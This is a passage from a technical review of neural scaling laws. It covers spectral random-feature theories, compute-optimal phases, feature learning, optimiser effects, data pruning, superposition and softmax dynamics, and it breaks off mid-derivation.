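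Width is the number of neurons per layer. In a deep network the parameter count N grows as the square of the width, so an exponent of 1 for width is an exponent of 0.5 for N. The experiments confirmed the exponent of 1 across several architectures, datasets and loss functions. The data test used networks of about 1,000 parameters, and the width test used training sets of about 100 examples. A forecaster who finds an exponent of 1 should check whether the loss is approaching a plateau, since little improvement remains in this regime.

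Maloney and colleagues also checked whether real data has the spectrum their model assumes. They measured small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 3,072 input values each, and Wikipedia text represented by GPT-2's 768-number embeddings. From about the tenth direction, both spectra fell approximately as power laws. Neither had a gap separating a few strong directions from a remainder that could be treated as noise. The power law ended in a steep drop near the number of examples or input values, whichever was smaller.

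This seems to imply that a model of these photographs could use no more than 3,072 directions, although the dataset has 50,000 training images. A linear transformation cannot raise that limit, because it adds only directions of zero strength. When they applied random weights followed by ReLU, a nonlinear step common in neural networks, the power law extended to many more directions. Their model replaces this nonlinear step by starting with $M$ hidden numbers, which makes the mathematics manageable.

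The loss also stops following the formula if N or D exceeds the hidden dimension $M$, because the spectrum ends there. Nobody knows the corresponding number for natural text or images, so the model predicts that the power law could fail but can't be used to estimate where.

### Training time and reused data

The formula of Maloney and colleagues describes a model that has finished training. To include training time, Bordelon and colleagues applied gradient flow to a similar random-feature model with separate values of $a$ and $b$. They used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the combined effect of many random quantities with an average response plus noise. The approximation becomes exact as the system grows. It gives these exponents when one resource is the bottleneck:

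| Bottleneck | Spectral model | With $a = b = \alpha+1$ | Skill model of Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time T | $(a-1)/b$ | α/(α+1) | α/(α+1) |
| Model size N | $a-1$ | α | α |
| Data D, reused | $a-1$ | α | α/(α+1) |
| Compute C = NT | $(a-1)/(b+1)$ | α/(α+2) | α/(α+2) |

The exponents for N and D cannot exceed $2b$, but this limit matters only for very easy tasks, which seem to be rare in natural data. Simulations with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1.25$, the values in the first table, matched the theory.

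Training time $T$ and model size $N$ have different exponents because a weak direction takes longer to learn than a strong one but needs no more features to represent. Since $b$ is normally greater than 1, compute-optimal training increases $T$ faster than $N$.

The two theories make different predictions about data because an example provides different information in each. In the skill model, an example helps with only one skill. In regression, every example is an equation involving all the directions, so D noise-free examples determine about D directions.

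Exponents fitted to language models are so uncertain that their ratio can hardly confirm or rule out the spectral model, although this difference makes the model look better at first. The corrected Chinchilla fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives nearly equal exponents, 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, as the spectral model predicts for reused data. But language models mostly train online, and Bordelon and colleagues find no separate data bottleneck in that case, so the data exponent should be $(a-1)/b$, as for training time. The ratio of the two exponents then gives $b \approx 0.95$ from the corrected fit and 1.21 from Hoffmann and colleagues' original one.

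When training reuses a fixed set of examples, the loss on those examples gradually drops below the loss on new ones. Early in training, the examples are nearly as good as fresh data, and the gap is proportional to $1/D$. With every pass, the model fits more of the accidental correlations in the training set, and the gap widens at a rate that depends on the task. A larger training set delays this. In a simulation with 128 examples, the training loss of models with more than 128 features eventually fell towards zero, while their loss on new examples levelled off and sometimes rose again.

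Bordelon and colleagues observed the same thing in transformers. Wider networks always did better when trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text without repetition, but they could overfit when trained repeatedly on 5 million tokens. A small exponent measured on repeated data may therefore reflect only a shortage of data.

Training time also affects the measured exponent for model size. Early in training, the gap between a finite model and an infinitely large one shrinks as $1/N$ whatever the task. The task-dependent exponent $a-1$ appears only later, so short runs could give an exponent that doesn't depend on the spectrum.

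In both the theory and the simulations, one larger model does better than the averaged outputs of several small ones at equal compute. Averaging removes the random differences between the small models, but they all miss roughly the same weak directions, which averaging cannot restore.

In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) examine a version with random noise in every training step. They give each direction its own equation of motion and show how the directions still affect one another. Directions that are uncorrelated in the full population look slightly correlated in a finite training set. The directions the model has yet to learn therefore slow the learning of all the others, and the loss falls more slowly than the simple sum over exponentials predicts.

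Noise has the opposite effect on the loss from learning. With $a = b = \alpha+1$, the error from unlearned directions falls as $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, while the error from accumulated noise grows as $T^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. Their sum has a minimum, so there is a best time to stop training:

$$T_{\text{best}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}$$

The noise variance is proportional to $1/\beta$, so doubling it halves the best stopping time. For a large model, the lowest loss falls as $(D\beta)^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling the noise variance raises the lowest loss by 26%, and doubling the data cancels the increase. Penalising large weights limits the increase in loss from training too long but hardly changes the lowest loss.

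In Kramp and colleagues' model, the data exponent is α/(α+1), smaller than the α of noise-free regression. They sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so more data strengthens the pull towards the target while the noise stays the same. Their simulations mostly used 100 examples and 100 features, and corrections for this small size were noticeable. The results apply to linear models, but they show that a noisy training procedure can reduce a data exponent even when the spectrum does not change.

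### What random layers do to a spectrum

The theory needs the spectrum of the features, whereas the spectrum of the raw data is easier to measure. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove that a random layer preserves the exponent under certain conditions. Their data is Gaussian with strengths proportional to $k^{-b}$, where $b$ is greater than 1. The layer multiplies it by a random Gaussian matrix and applies a polynomial of degree $p$ to each result. For nearly all of the N output directions, the strengths are then, up to a constant factor,

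$$\lambda_k \approx \left(\frac{\left[\ln(k+1)\right]^{p-1}}{k}\right)^{b}$$

The exponent is still $b$, and the logarithm disappears when $p = 1$. For higher $p$, the layer can extend the power law to more directions than there are inputs, up to roughly the number of inputs raised to the power $p$. This proves, for polynomials, the kind of extension that Maloney and colleagues had observed with ReLU. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, but numerical experiments showed similar behaviour, including on real images instead of Gaussian data.

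In practice, the logarithmic correction can change the measured exponent substantially. With $b = 1.31$ and polynomials of degree two and three, Paquette and colleagues fitted exponents of only 1.06 to 1.17 over directions 11 to 200. Assuming $a = b$ and calculating the exponent for model size from these fits would give 0.06 to 0.17 instead of 0.31. For the cubic, the local exponent approaches the slope predicted by the formula only after a billion or more directions, far more than a researcher could measure.

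Real networks have several layers, so changes to the spectrum can accumulate. Paquette and colleagues followed the spectrum of CIFAR-10 images through three kinds of network and found that it remained close to a power law at every layer. In plain networks with random weights, the spectrum became flatter from layer to layer. After training, the last layer's exponent was between 1.40 and 1.53, compared with 1.35 for the input. So these networks preserve the power-law form fairly robustly but can change its exponent.

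### Measuring a spectrum

For a neural network, the natural features to measure are the derivatives of its output with respect to each parameter. The linearised network is a linear model in these features, and their kernel is the neural tangent kernel.

Calculating this kernel for every pair in a sample of inputs gives a square matrix. Its eigenvalues, divided by the number of inputs, estimate the strengths $\lambda_k$, and a line fitted to them on a log-log plot has slope $-b$. Finding $a$ also requires the correct outputs. Projecting them onto the matrix's eigenvectors gives the fraction of the target that the strongest $k$ directions explain, and the unexplained remainder should fall as $k^{-(a-1)}$. The remainder is easier to fit than the individual shares, which fluctuate a lot.

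The fit should leave out the first few directions, which often don't follow the power law, and the steep drop at the end, which the finite sample causes. Repeating the measurement with a larger sample shows which part of the curve is stable.

Bordelon and colleagues did this for a Wide ResNet, an image network, trained to distinguish living things from objects in CIFAR-5M, a large collection of small images. They found $b \approx 2.0$ and $a \approx 1.15$. The predicted exponents are 0.15 for model size, 0.075 for training time and 0.05 for compute, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Linearised versions of the network agreed very well with the prediction for compute.

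The ordinary networks' loss fell considerably faster with compute, and their kernel kept changing throughout training. The spectrum at initialisation describes the features that random weights provide, but feature learning can strengthen the directions that the target uses. With $b = 2$, a direction ranked 1,000th takes about a million steps to learn, but if training moves it up to 10th place, it takes about 100. A forecast based on the initial spectrum cannot include this change.

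Measuring the spectrum after training only partly solves the problem, because the learned features depend on the amount of data and training, and a larger run may produce different ones. A steeper spectrum also doesn't guarantee faster improvement. If $a$ stays the same, increasing $b$ reduces the exponent for training time, because the weak directions that still contribute to the target become even slower to learn. Improvement is faster when more of the target lies in the strong directions, which can't be determined from the eigenvalues alone.

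A direct check is to train the network and its linearised version on the same small budgets and compare their slopes. If the slopes agree, the initial spectrum is a reasonable basis for an estimate at somewhat larger budgets. If the ordinary network already improves faster, as the Wide ResNet did, the exponent depends partly on something that isn't in the initial spectrum.

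## What changes the exponent and what changes only the constant

The Wide ResNet improved faster than its initial spectrum predicted, so the data alone doesn't determine an exponent. A good choice of model size, optimiser or training examples can lower the whole loss curve by a constant factor or make it steeper, and these two changes affect a forecast very differently.

Suppose the excess loss is $C^{-0.2}$, with compute measured in units of a small pilot run. Method A needs a tenth of the compute to reach any given loss, so its excess loss is $(10C)^{-0.2}$, or $0.63\,C^{-0.2}$. Method B leaves the pilot run's loss unchanged but raises the exponent to 0.25.

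| Compute | Excess loss, original | Method A | Method B | Compute saved by A | Compute saved by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 10 times | None |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1 million | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 100 million | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 10 times | 100 times |

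Anyone who tested both methods only up to 100 units would choose A, although B is better beyond 10,000. Comparing the compute that the old and new methods need to reach the same loss, at several losses, shows whether the exponent changed or only the constant. As the loss falls, the ratio stays flat if only the constant changed and keeps growing if the exponent did.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. With a floor of 1.9 subtracted from the loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer at a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much at 2.5, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, saved a roughly constant factor of compute, as did modernising an early transformer design.

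### How to split compute between size and training

The spectral model gave a compute exponent of $(a-1)/(b+1)$, where the strengths of the input directions fall as $k^{-b}$ and their contributions to the target as $k^{-a}$. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, show that this holds only for some tasks. They trained the random-feature model online with small random batches and found four terms in the loss. When $b > 1$, these are, up to constants,

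$$L \approx T^{-(a-1)/b} + N^{-\min(a-1,\,b)} + N^{-1}\,T^{-(1-1/b)} + T^{-(2-1/b)}$$

The first two terms are the familiar ones for unlearned directions and the plateau. The third, which appears only if $a > b+1$, is a distortion that arises because random mixing spreads a little of each strong direction over many weak ones, which gradient descent learns slowly. The last term is noise from the random batches.

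At the compute-optimal split, two of these terms are in balance, and which two depends on $a$ and $b$.

| Phase | Condition | Terms in balance | Best N grows as | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | $b>1$, $a<b+1$ | Unlearned directions and plateau | $C^{1/(b+1)}$ | $(a-1)/(b+1)$ |
| II | $b>1$, $b+1<a<2b$ | Unlearned directions and distortion | $C^{(a-b)/a}$ | $(a-1)/a$ |
| III | $b>1$, $a>2b$ | Noise and distortion | $C^{1/2}$ | $1-1/(2b)$ |
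| Ib | $b<1$, $1<a<b+1$ | Unlearned directions and plateau | $C^{1/2}$ | $(a-1)/2$ |
| IVa | $0.59<b<1$, $a>b+1$ | Noise and plateau | $C^{1/2}$ | $b/2$ |

The two remaining regions, Ic and IVb, have longer formulas. If $a$ is below 1, the loss doesn't follow a power law in this set-up.

In phase Ia, the best plan is to train a model until it reaches its plateau. With $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$, a tenfold increase in compute should go into 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.6 times as many steps. In phases II and III, training to the plateau wastes compute, because once distortion dominates, stopping and training a larger model is always better.

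In one simulation with $a=2.8$ and $b=1.4$, on the border between phases II and III, Paquette and colleagues measured a compute exponent of 0.648; the predicted value was 0.643. The best model size grew as $C^{0.51}$ or $C^{0.53}$, depending on the fitting method; the prediction was $C^{0.5}$.

"4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws" presents the square-root rule, which covers a large part of the table, as theoretical support for Chinchilla's equal growth of N and D. Phase III requires a compute exponent above 0.5 and phase IVa one above 0.29, but the refitted Chinchilla formula implies about 0.18. The only square-root phase left is Ib, where $b$ is below 1. The ratio of the refitted exponents had already suggested a $b$ of about 0.95, though with great uncertainty.

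The measured exponents also settle slowly, and were still drifting after a day of computing on one A100 GPU. Near a border between phases the drift can last far longer, so two careful experiments on the same task could give different exponents if they were run at different scales. Paquette and colleagues suggest that about 1,000 parameters are enough if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is acceptable. For a language model with a compute exponent of 0.18, that error would be more than a quarter of the exponent.

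### When feature learning helps

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, added feature learning to the random-feature model. Their network is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\, w\cdot A\,\psi(x)$$

where $\psi(x)$ lists the ideal features of an infinitely wide network and the matrix $A$ mixes them into the N features that the model has. Training adjusts both $w$ and $A$, and a constant $\gamma$ sets how fast $A$ changes. With $\gamma = 0$ the features stay random. A restriction on the updates keeps the learned features within the span of the original N, because otherwise even a model with one feature could represent the whole target. Training can therefore strengthen useful directions but can't add new ones.

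Let $s = (a-1)/b$ be the exponent for training time with fixed features. If $s$ is greater than 1, feature learning improves only the constant. If $s$ is less than 1, which Bordelon and colleagues call a hard task, the exponent rises to

$$\chi = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

This follows from feedback between the features and the speed of learning. On a hard task, the features strengthen during training in proportion to $T^{1-\chi}$, and stronger features learn faster. Over the whole run, this has the same effect as training fixed features for a time proportional to $T^{2-\chi}$. The loss therefore falls as $T^{-s(2-\chi)}$, so its exponent $\chi$ must equal $s(2-\chi)$, and solving for $\chi$ gives the formula.

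The features keep strengthening only if the target requires ever larger weights as the network learns more directions. The squares of the target weights, $(w_k^*)^2$, fall as $k^{-(a-b)}$, and their sum is infinite when $a < b+1$. This is equivalent to $s<1$, and for $b > 1$ it is the condition for phase Ia. On easier tasks the sum is finite, the features stop strengthening, and the exponent returns to $s$.

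| Task | Fixed features, T | Learned features, T | Fixed features, C | Learned features, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1.5$, $b=1.25$ | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| $a=1.15$, $b=2.0$ (Wide ResNet on CIFAR-5M) | 0.075 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| $a=3$, $b=1.6$ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

For the Wide ResNet's spectrum, halving the loss would take about 15,000 times as much compute instead of a million times as much. The exponent for model size stays at $a-1$, since reweighting N features doesn't add new ones. Because training is more productive, the best model for a hard task is somewhat larger and trained for fewer steps than before. The best N grows as $C^{2/(a+b+1)}$, which for the first row is $C^{0.53}$ instead of $C^{0.44}$.

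Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on four-layer nonlinear networks learning functions on a circle. They varied $s$ by changing either the function or the network's activation, and the predicted exponents were accurate for hard and easy tasks. The formula also matched networks trained on a million artificial images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M it matched at first, but with strong feature learning the loss later fell faster than predicted, perhaps because real networks can build features outside the original span.

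The steeper slope takes around $\gamma^{-1/(1-\chi)}$ steps to appear, so short runs can show the fixed-feature exponent and make a forecast too pessimistic.

### Optimisers and the frequencies of words

The formulas for $b > 1$ don't cover word frequencies. By Zipf's law, the $k$-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$, which corresponds to $b = 1$, or a tail exponent α of zero. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses how the two optimisers perform in this case. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. The one in the paper has a separate weight for every pair of tokens and is trained on squared error, using the exact gradient over the whole dataset.

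Gradient descent learns the row of weights for a token at a speed proportional to the token's frequency. Under Zipf's law, the tokens ranked 10 to 100 account for as much of the loss as those ranked 100 to 1,000, so each tenfold increase in training removes about the same amount. For a large vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the share of the excess loss left after $T$ steps is

$$1 - \frac{\ln 2T}{\ln V}$$

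This is a straight line when plotted against $\ln T$, not a power law. When the model's loss is summed over 32,000 tokens, it takes about 40 steps to remove half the excess loss, 3,800 to remove 90% and 23,000 to remove 99%.

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its slope, so the weights for rare tokens move as fast as those for common ones. Kunstner and Bach use it as a simple stand-in for Adam. With the step size tuned to the length of the run, the share left after $T$ steps eventually falls as $V/(6.6\,T^2)$, a power law with an exponent of 2. For a vocabulary of $V = 32{,}000$ tokens, removing 90% takes about 200 steps and removing 99% takes about 700. Kunstner and Bach estimate a hundredfold advantage for common vocabulary sizes, but they compare only the powers of $V$. With the constants included, the advantage is about 20-fold to 30-fold for 32,000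 tokens.

Sign descent's advantage over gradient descent depends on how quickly word frequencies fall. If they fall clearly faster than $1/k$, the number of steps gradient descent needs doesn't grow with the vocabulary size $V$, while sign descent still needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{V}$. On real word pairs from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, both optimisers followed the predicted curves closely. The theory leaves out random batches, momentum and cross-entropy, all of which matter in training a language model.

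Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, removed the optimiser from the problem to isolate the effect of model size. They give each token a fixed random list of $h$ numbers, its embedding, and train only the weights that turn embeddings into predictions. The model then has $hV$ trainable parameters instead of $V^2$. They fit these weights as well as possible, so any excess loss comes from having too few of them or too little data. With plentiful data, the share of the initial excess that remains is $h\nu$, where $\nu$ solves

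$$h = \sum_{k=1}^{V}\frac{p_k}{p_k+\nu}$$

Each term in the sum is close to 1 for a token much more frequent than $\nu$ and close to 0 for a much rarer one, so $\nu$ is roughly the frequency at which the embedding runs out of room. There are three cases:

- If frequencies fall faster than $1/k$, the excess follows the power law $h^{-\alpha}$.
- If they fall as $1/k$, the share left approaches $1-\ln h/\ln V$ for large vocabularies, nearly the same formula as for gradient descent, with width in place of training time.
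- If they fall more slowly, the excess in a very large vocabulary hardly changes until $h$ is a sizeable fraction of $V$.

For $1/k$ frequencies and 50,000 tokens, solving the equation gives a remaining share of 50% at a width of 1,000, 42% at 2,000 and 34% at 4,000. Each doubling of the width removes about 8 percentage points, so the decline isn't a power law.

Experiments on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on OpenWebText closely matched the predictions. The theory recovers the form of the classical scaling laws, as Enoch and Dohmatob say, but only in the first case. They measured a frequency exponent of 0.94 for both datasets, which belongs to the third. So in this model, the frequencies of single words don't explain a language model's power law. It is unclear how learned embeddings would change the result.

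Momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, can also change the exponent. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) analysed it in the same random-feature model as Paquette and colleagues. Ordinary momentum leaves the exponents of stochastic gradient descent unchanged, but adjusting the momentum settings to the model size and the spectrum improves the exponents over a wide range of tasks. LSTMs trained on text showed the same advantage.

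For large language models, the evidence so far mostly suggests changes in the constant rather than the exponent. Much of it concerns Muon, an optimiser that equalises the strength of each layer's update across directions. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimiser needed 48% to 52% of the compute of AdamW, the standard version of Adam, with a slight improvement in larger models. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), AdamW used 1.55 times as much compute as Muon, and both had an exponent of about 0.05. Those fits did not include a loss floor, so 0.05 is probably too low, but the curves were nearly parallel.

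Other measurements suggest that the gain shrinks. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a speed-up that fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted Hoffmann's formula to each optimiser separately and predicted that Muon would do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted losses are 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW, a gap smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW). The exponents are also hard to compare because the fits gave the optimisers different loss floors, 1.81 and 1.73, although the entropy of the text can't depend on the optimiser.

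### Choosing the training examples

A power law in D means that each new example adds less than the one before, because most of what it contains is already known. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked whether one could avoid this by discarding the redundant examples. They solved the problem for a perceptron, which multiplies its inputs by N weights, adds them up and outputs the sign of the sum. A teacher perceptron labels D random inputs, and a student learns from a selection of them:

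1. Train a probe, another perceptron, briefly on all D examples.
2. Measure each example's margin, which is its distance from the boundary between the probe's two answers. A small margin makes an example hard.
3. Keep a fraction $f$ of the examples, those with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student to completion on the $fD$ examples kept.

Without selection, the student's error falls as $N/D$, an exponent of 1. If $f$ is fixed, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept and then returns to an exponent of 1, so selection improves only the constant. Keeping the decline exponential requires discarding a larger fraction as the dataset grows, so that each kept example continues to provide a fixed amount of information about the teacher. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes at most about 2.3 more kept examples per weight, while random selection would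 need ten times as many examples.

The result depends on ranking the examples almost perfectly. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Below that limit on $f$, the power law returns. The result also requires plenty of initial data. When data is scarce, the student does better with the easiest examples, which show roughly where the boundary lies.

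The exponential fall in error also applies only to the number of examples kept. The probe has to learn from the same labelled pool, and no selection method can extract more information than the pool contains, so the error still can't fall faster than $N/D$, where $D$ is the total number of examples collected. For the error to fall exponentially with the number kept, the pool must therefore grow exponentially. Selection can greatly reduce the compute needed for training, but it doesn't remove the need to collect and score the data.

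Sorscher and colleagues found the predicted pattern in image networks. On CIFAR-10, keeping hard examples helped with a large dataset and hurt with a small one. Error fell faster than a power law over the range tested on CIFAR-10, house-number photographs and ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. For the house numbers, error returned to a power law when the probe used to score examples was trained for 4 passes instead of 40. Most of the ranking methods they compared worked poorly on ImageNet, but the best could match training on the full dataset with about 80% of it, a constant-factor reduction.

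Later work confirmed that ranking is the weak point. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selection by score generally fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less, which is where any exponential improvement would have to occur. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives when a selected dataset beats the full one, which can happen if compute is limited or labels are unreliable, and experiments on ImageNet agreed. These gains are useful to a developer with a fixed budget, but they don't show that a large network's error can keep falling exponentially.

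### Evidence from trained networks

| Intervention | Solvable model | Effect in the model | Confirmed in a large network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better split of compute | Paquette and colleagues | Exponent for the best N depends on the phase | Chinchilla confirmed the value of rebalancing; nobody has identified a language model's phase |
| Feature learning | Bordelon and colleagues | Time exponent up to doubles on hard tasks, unchanged on easy ones | Only in small image networks, one of which improved faster than predicted |
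| Sign-based updates | Kunstner and Bach | Logarithmic improvement becomes a power law for Zipf frequencies | Only in a bigram model; Adam's gain over gradient descent looked constant in transformers |
| Momentum adapted to size | Ferbach and colleagues | Better exponents for time and compute | In LSTMs trained on text |
| Wider random embeddings | Enoch and Dohmatob | Power law only if frequencies fall faster than $1/k$ | Only in bigram models |
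| Keeping hard examples | Sorscher and colleagues | Exponential in examples kept, with near-perfect ranking | Partly, on image datasets; about a fifth saved on ImageNet |
| Muon instead of AdamW | None of these | Not derived | Constant saving in most tests, shrinking in others |
| Transformer instead of LSTM | None of these | Not derived | Yes, the saving grew with compute over the range tested |

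## Power laws that do not come from the data

Most of the derivations so far start with a power law in the data, in either the skill frequencies or the spectrum, and show that it produces a power law in the loss. One way to test whether the power law in the data is necessary is to train networks on artificial data without one.

### Random walks on a random graph

Barkeshli and colleagues generated sequences from random walks on a graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges. They placed the edges at random, so each node has roughly 13 neighbours and none has far more than the rest. Each step moves to one of the current node's neighbours with equal probability. Each node is a token, and a two-layer transformer is trained to predict the next one. Neither the node frequencies nor the transition probabilities follow a power law, and the correlation between steps decays exponentially with distance.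 The manifold argument doesn't obviously apply either, because the tokens are discrete symbols.

The loss still fell approximately as a power law towards a floor, with mean exponents of 1.03 for N and 0.75 for D.

A learner that only counts transitions gives a baseline for D. Suppose a node has $d$ neighbours and appears $n$ times in the data. The counted frequency of a neighbour with true probability $p_i$ then has a random error with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n$. Expanding the cross-entropy to second order in these errors gives an average excess loss of

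$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n\,p_i}=\frac{d-1}{2n}$$

A common node has more examples, which reduces its error, but it also counts for more in the average, and the two effects cancel exactly. Over the whole graph, the excess is the sum of $(d-1)/2$ over all nodes, divided by D. This is about 49,000/D, or 0.049 for a million tokens and 0.0049 for ten million. Once every transition has appeared many times, sampling error alone therefore produces a power law with an exponent of 1, whatever the node frequencies. Bahri and colleagues described this variance-limited regime.

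The transformer improved more slowly than this baseline, so it must have had other sources of error. Its exponents also changed with the graph. The table includes further experiments with two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic artificial text.

| Training data | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges | 1.03 | 0.75 |
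| Random graph, 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Graph with power-law numbers of neighbours, 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Token pairs with the frequencies of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Adding a power law to the graph's connections changed the exponents less than changing the graph's size did. So the data affects the exponents, but not mainly through any power law it contains. In the lower half of the table, nearly all of the drop in the exponent for N comes in the step from token pairs to text from a one-layer transformer.

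These are only approximate power laws. On the 8,000-node random graph, an exponential curve's mean squared error was about 7 times the power law's for N and 24 times for D. On the largest graph, the ratios were only 3 for N and 8 for D, well below the 50 to 100 that Barkeshli and colleagues report in general for D. The random-graph results also depended on a careful search over learning rates.

The power law in N might come from the training procedure. At a fixed D, every model takes the same number of steps, and the larger ones reach a lower loss. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that small models could often represent a better solution but fail to find it. They write that the power law in N might disappear with the best possible optimiser for each size.

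### Packing features into too few dimensions

A language model represents each token as a direction in a space with $h$ dimensions, where $h$ is the model's width. A typical vocabulary has over 50,000 tokens, while $h$ is at most a few thousand, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Representing more features than the space has dimensions is called superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that superposition produces a power law whose exponent hardly depends on the data.

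Their argument uses a geometric bound from 1974. Take $n$ vectors of length 1 in $h$ dimensions, and write the overlap of every pair, $w_i\cdot w_j$, in an $n\times n$ table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $h$ of them can differ from zero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each of those $h$ equals $n/h$. That sum is then $n^2/h$, and it also equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the $n$ diagonal ones and averaging over the other entries gives

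$$\text{average of }(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n-h}{h(n-1)} \approx \frac{1}{h}$$

when $n$ is much larger than $h$. For 50,000 vectors, the bound is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Randomly chosen directions have an average of $1/h$, so a network needs no delicate arrangement to get close to it.

If the network stores feature $j$ with strength $v$, reading out feature $i$ picks up a false signal of $v\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$, which adds its square to a squared-error loss. The loss from interference therefore falls as $1/h$. Cross-entropy gives the same result if the overlaps are small, because its leading width-dependent term is also a sum of squared overlaps.

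To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compress a list of features into $h$ numbers and reconstruct it. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a term in the optimiser that shrinks the weights at every step. Ordinary weight decay led to weak superposition, where the network stores roughly the $h$ most common features cleanly and ignores the rest. Negative weight decay, which pushes each feature's vector towards length 1, led to strong superposition, where the network stores all the features with some overlap.

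With weak superposition, the loss comes from the ignored features. It is the tail sum from the skill model, with features in place of skills, so it falls as $h^{-\alpha}$ if the frequencies have tail exponent α. In an experiment with 10,240 features, the loss under weak superposition followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did, while under strong superposition it followed a power law for all three frequency distributions tested. The exponents under strong superposition were $1.01\pm0.05$ for frequencies that fell exponentially, $1.0\pm0.1$ for frequencies that followed a power law, and $0.89\pm0.05$ for frequencies that fell linearly.

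Very uneven frequencies change this result. Only about $h^2/2$ vectors can keep their overlaps near the minimum, so the network crowds the rarer features together, and in the worst case these contribute a loss proportional to $h^{-2\alpha}$. In the experiments, the exponent was roughly

$$\max(1,\;2\alpha)$$

so the frequencies mattered only when α was above 0.5. This rule is an observation rather than a derivation, and it is a surprising one. If the two contributions simply added up, the slower-falling one would dominate at large widths and the smaller exponent would win. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts the error towards whichever group of features gives the faster decline, but they cannot predict when it switches. For a language model the rare features may not matter, because at a width of 1,000 there is room for about 500,000 vectors with small overlaps, ten times the size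 of a typical vocabulary.

They then examined four families of open language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. In the matrices that turn internal representations into token scores, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/h$. The loss, after subtracting a constant for each family and test dataset, fell with an exponent of $0.91\pm0.04$ in width. The rule predicts an exponent of 1, since the tail exponent of the token frequencies was near zero. This agreement is encouraging, but wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. The team also didn't vary the amount of superposition in a language model to see whether the exponent would change.

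### Why training with softmax slows down

Superposition concerns model size, but a separate argument covers training time. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (February 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues trace the slow decline of the loss to the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores across tokens. When $\sigma$ is small, all tokens have similar probabilities, and when it is large, one token has nearly all the probability. Suppose a network's scores are $\sigma u_i$ and the correct scores are $\sigma^* u_i$, with $\sigma^*$ much larger than $\sigma$. The network already ranks the tokens correctly, so it only has to increase $\sigma$, which makes its predictions more confident.

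Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two largest $u_i$ for a given input. The network gives the runner-up $e^{-\sigma\Delta}$ times the probability of the top token, while the correct distribution puts nearly everything on the top token. If we ignore the other tokens, the excess loss on this input is $\ln(1+e^{-\sigma\Delta})$. This is close to zero unless $\Delta$ is smaller than about $1/\sigma$, so almost all the loss comes from near ties. If the density of inputs with gaps close to zero is $\rho$, the average excess loss is

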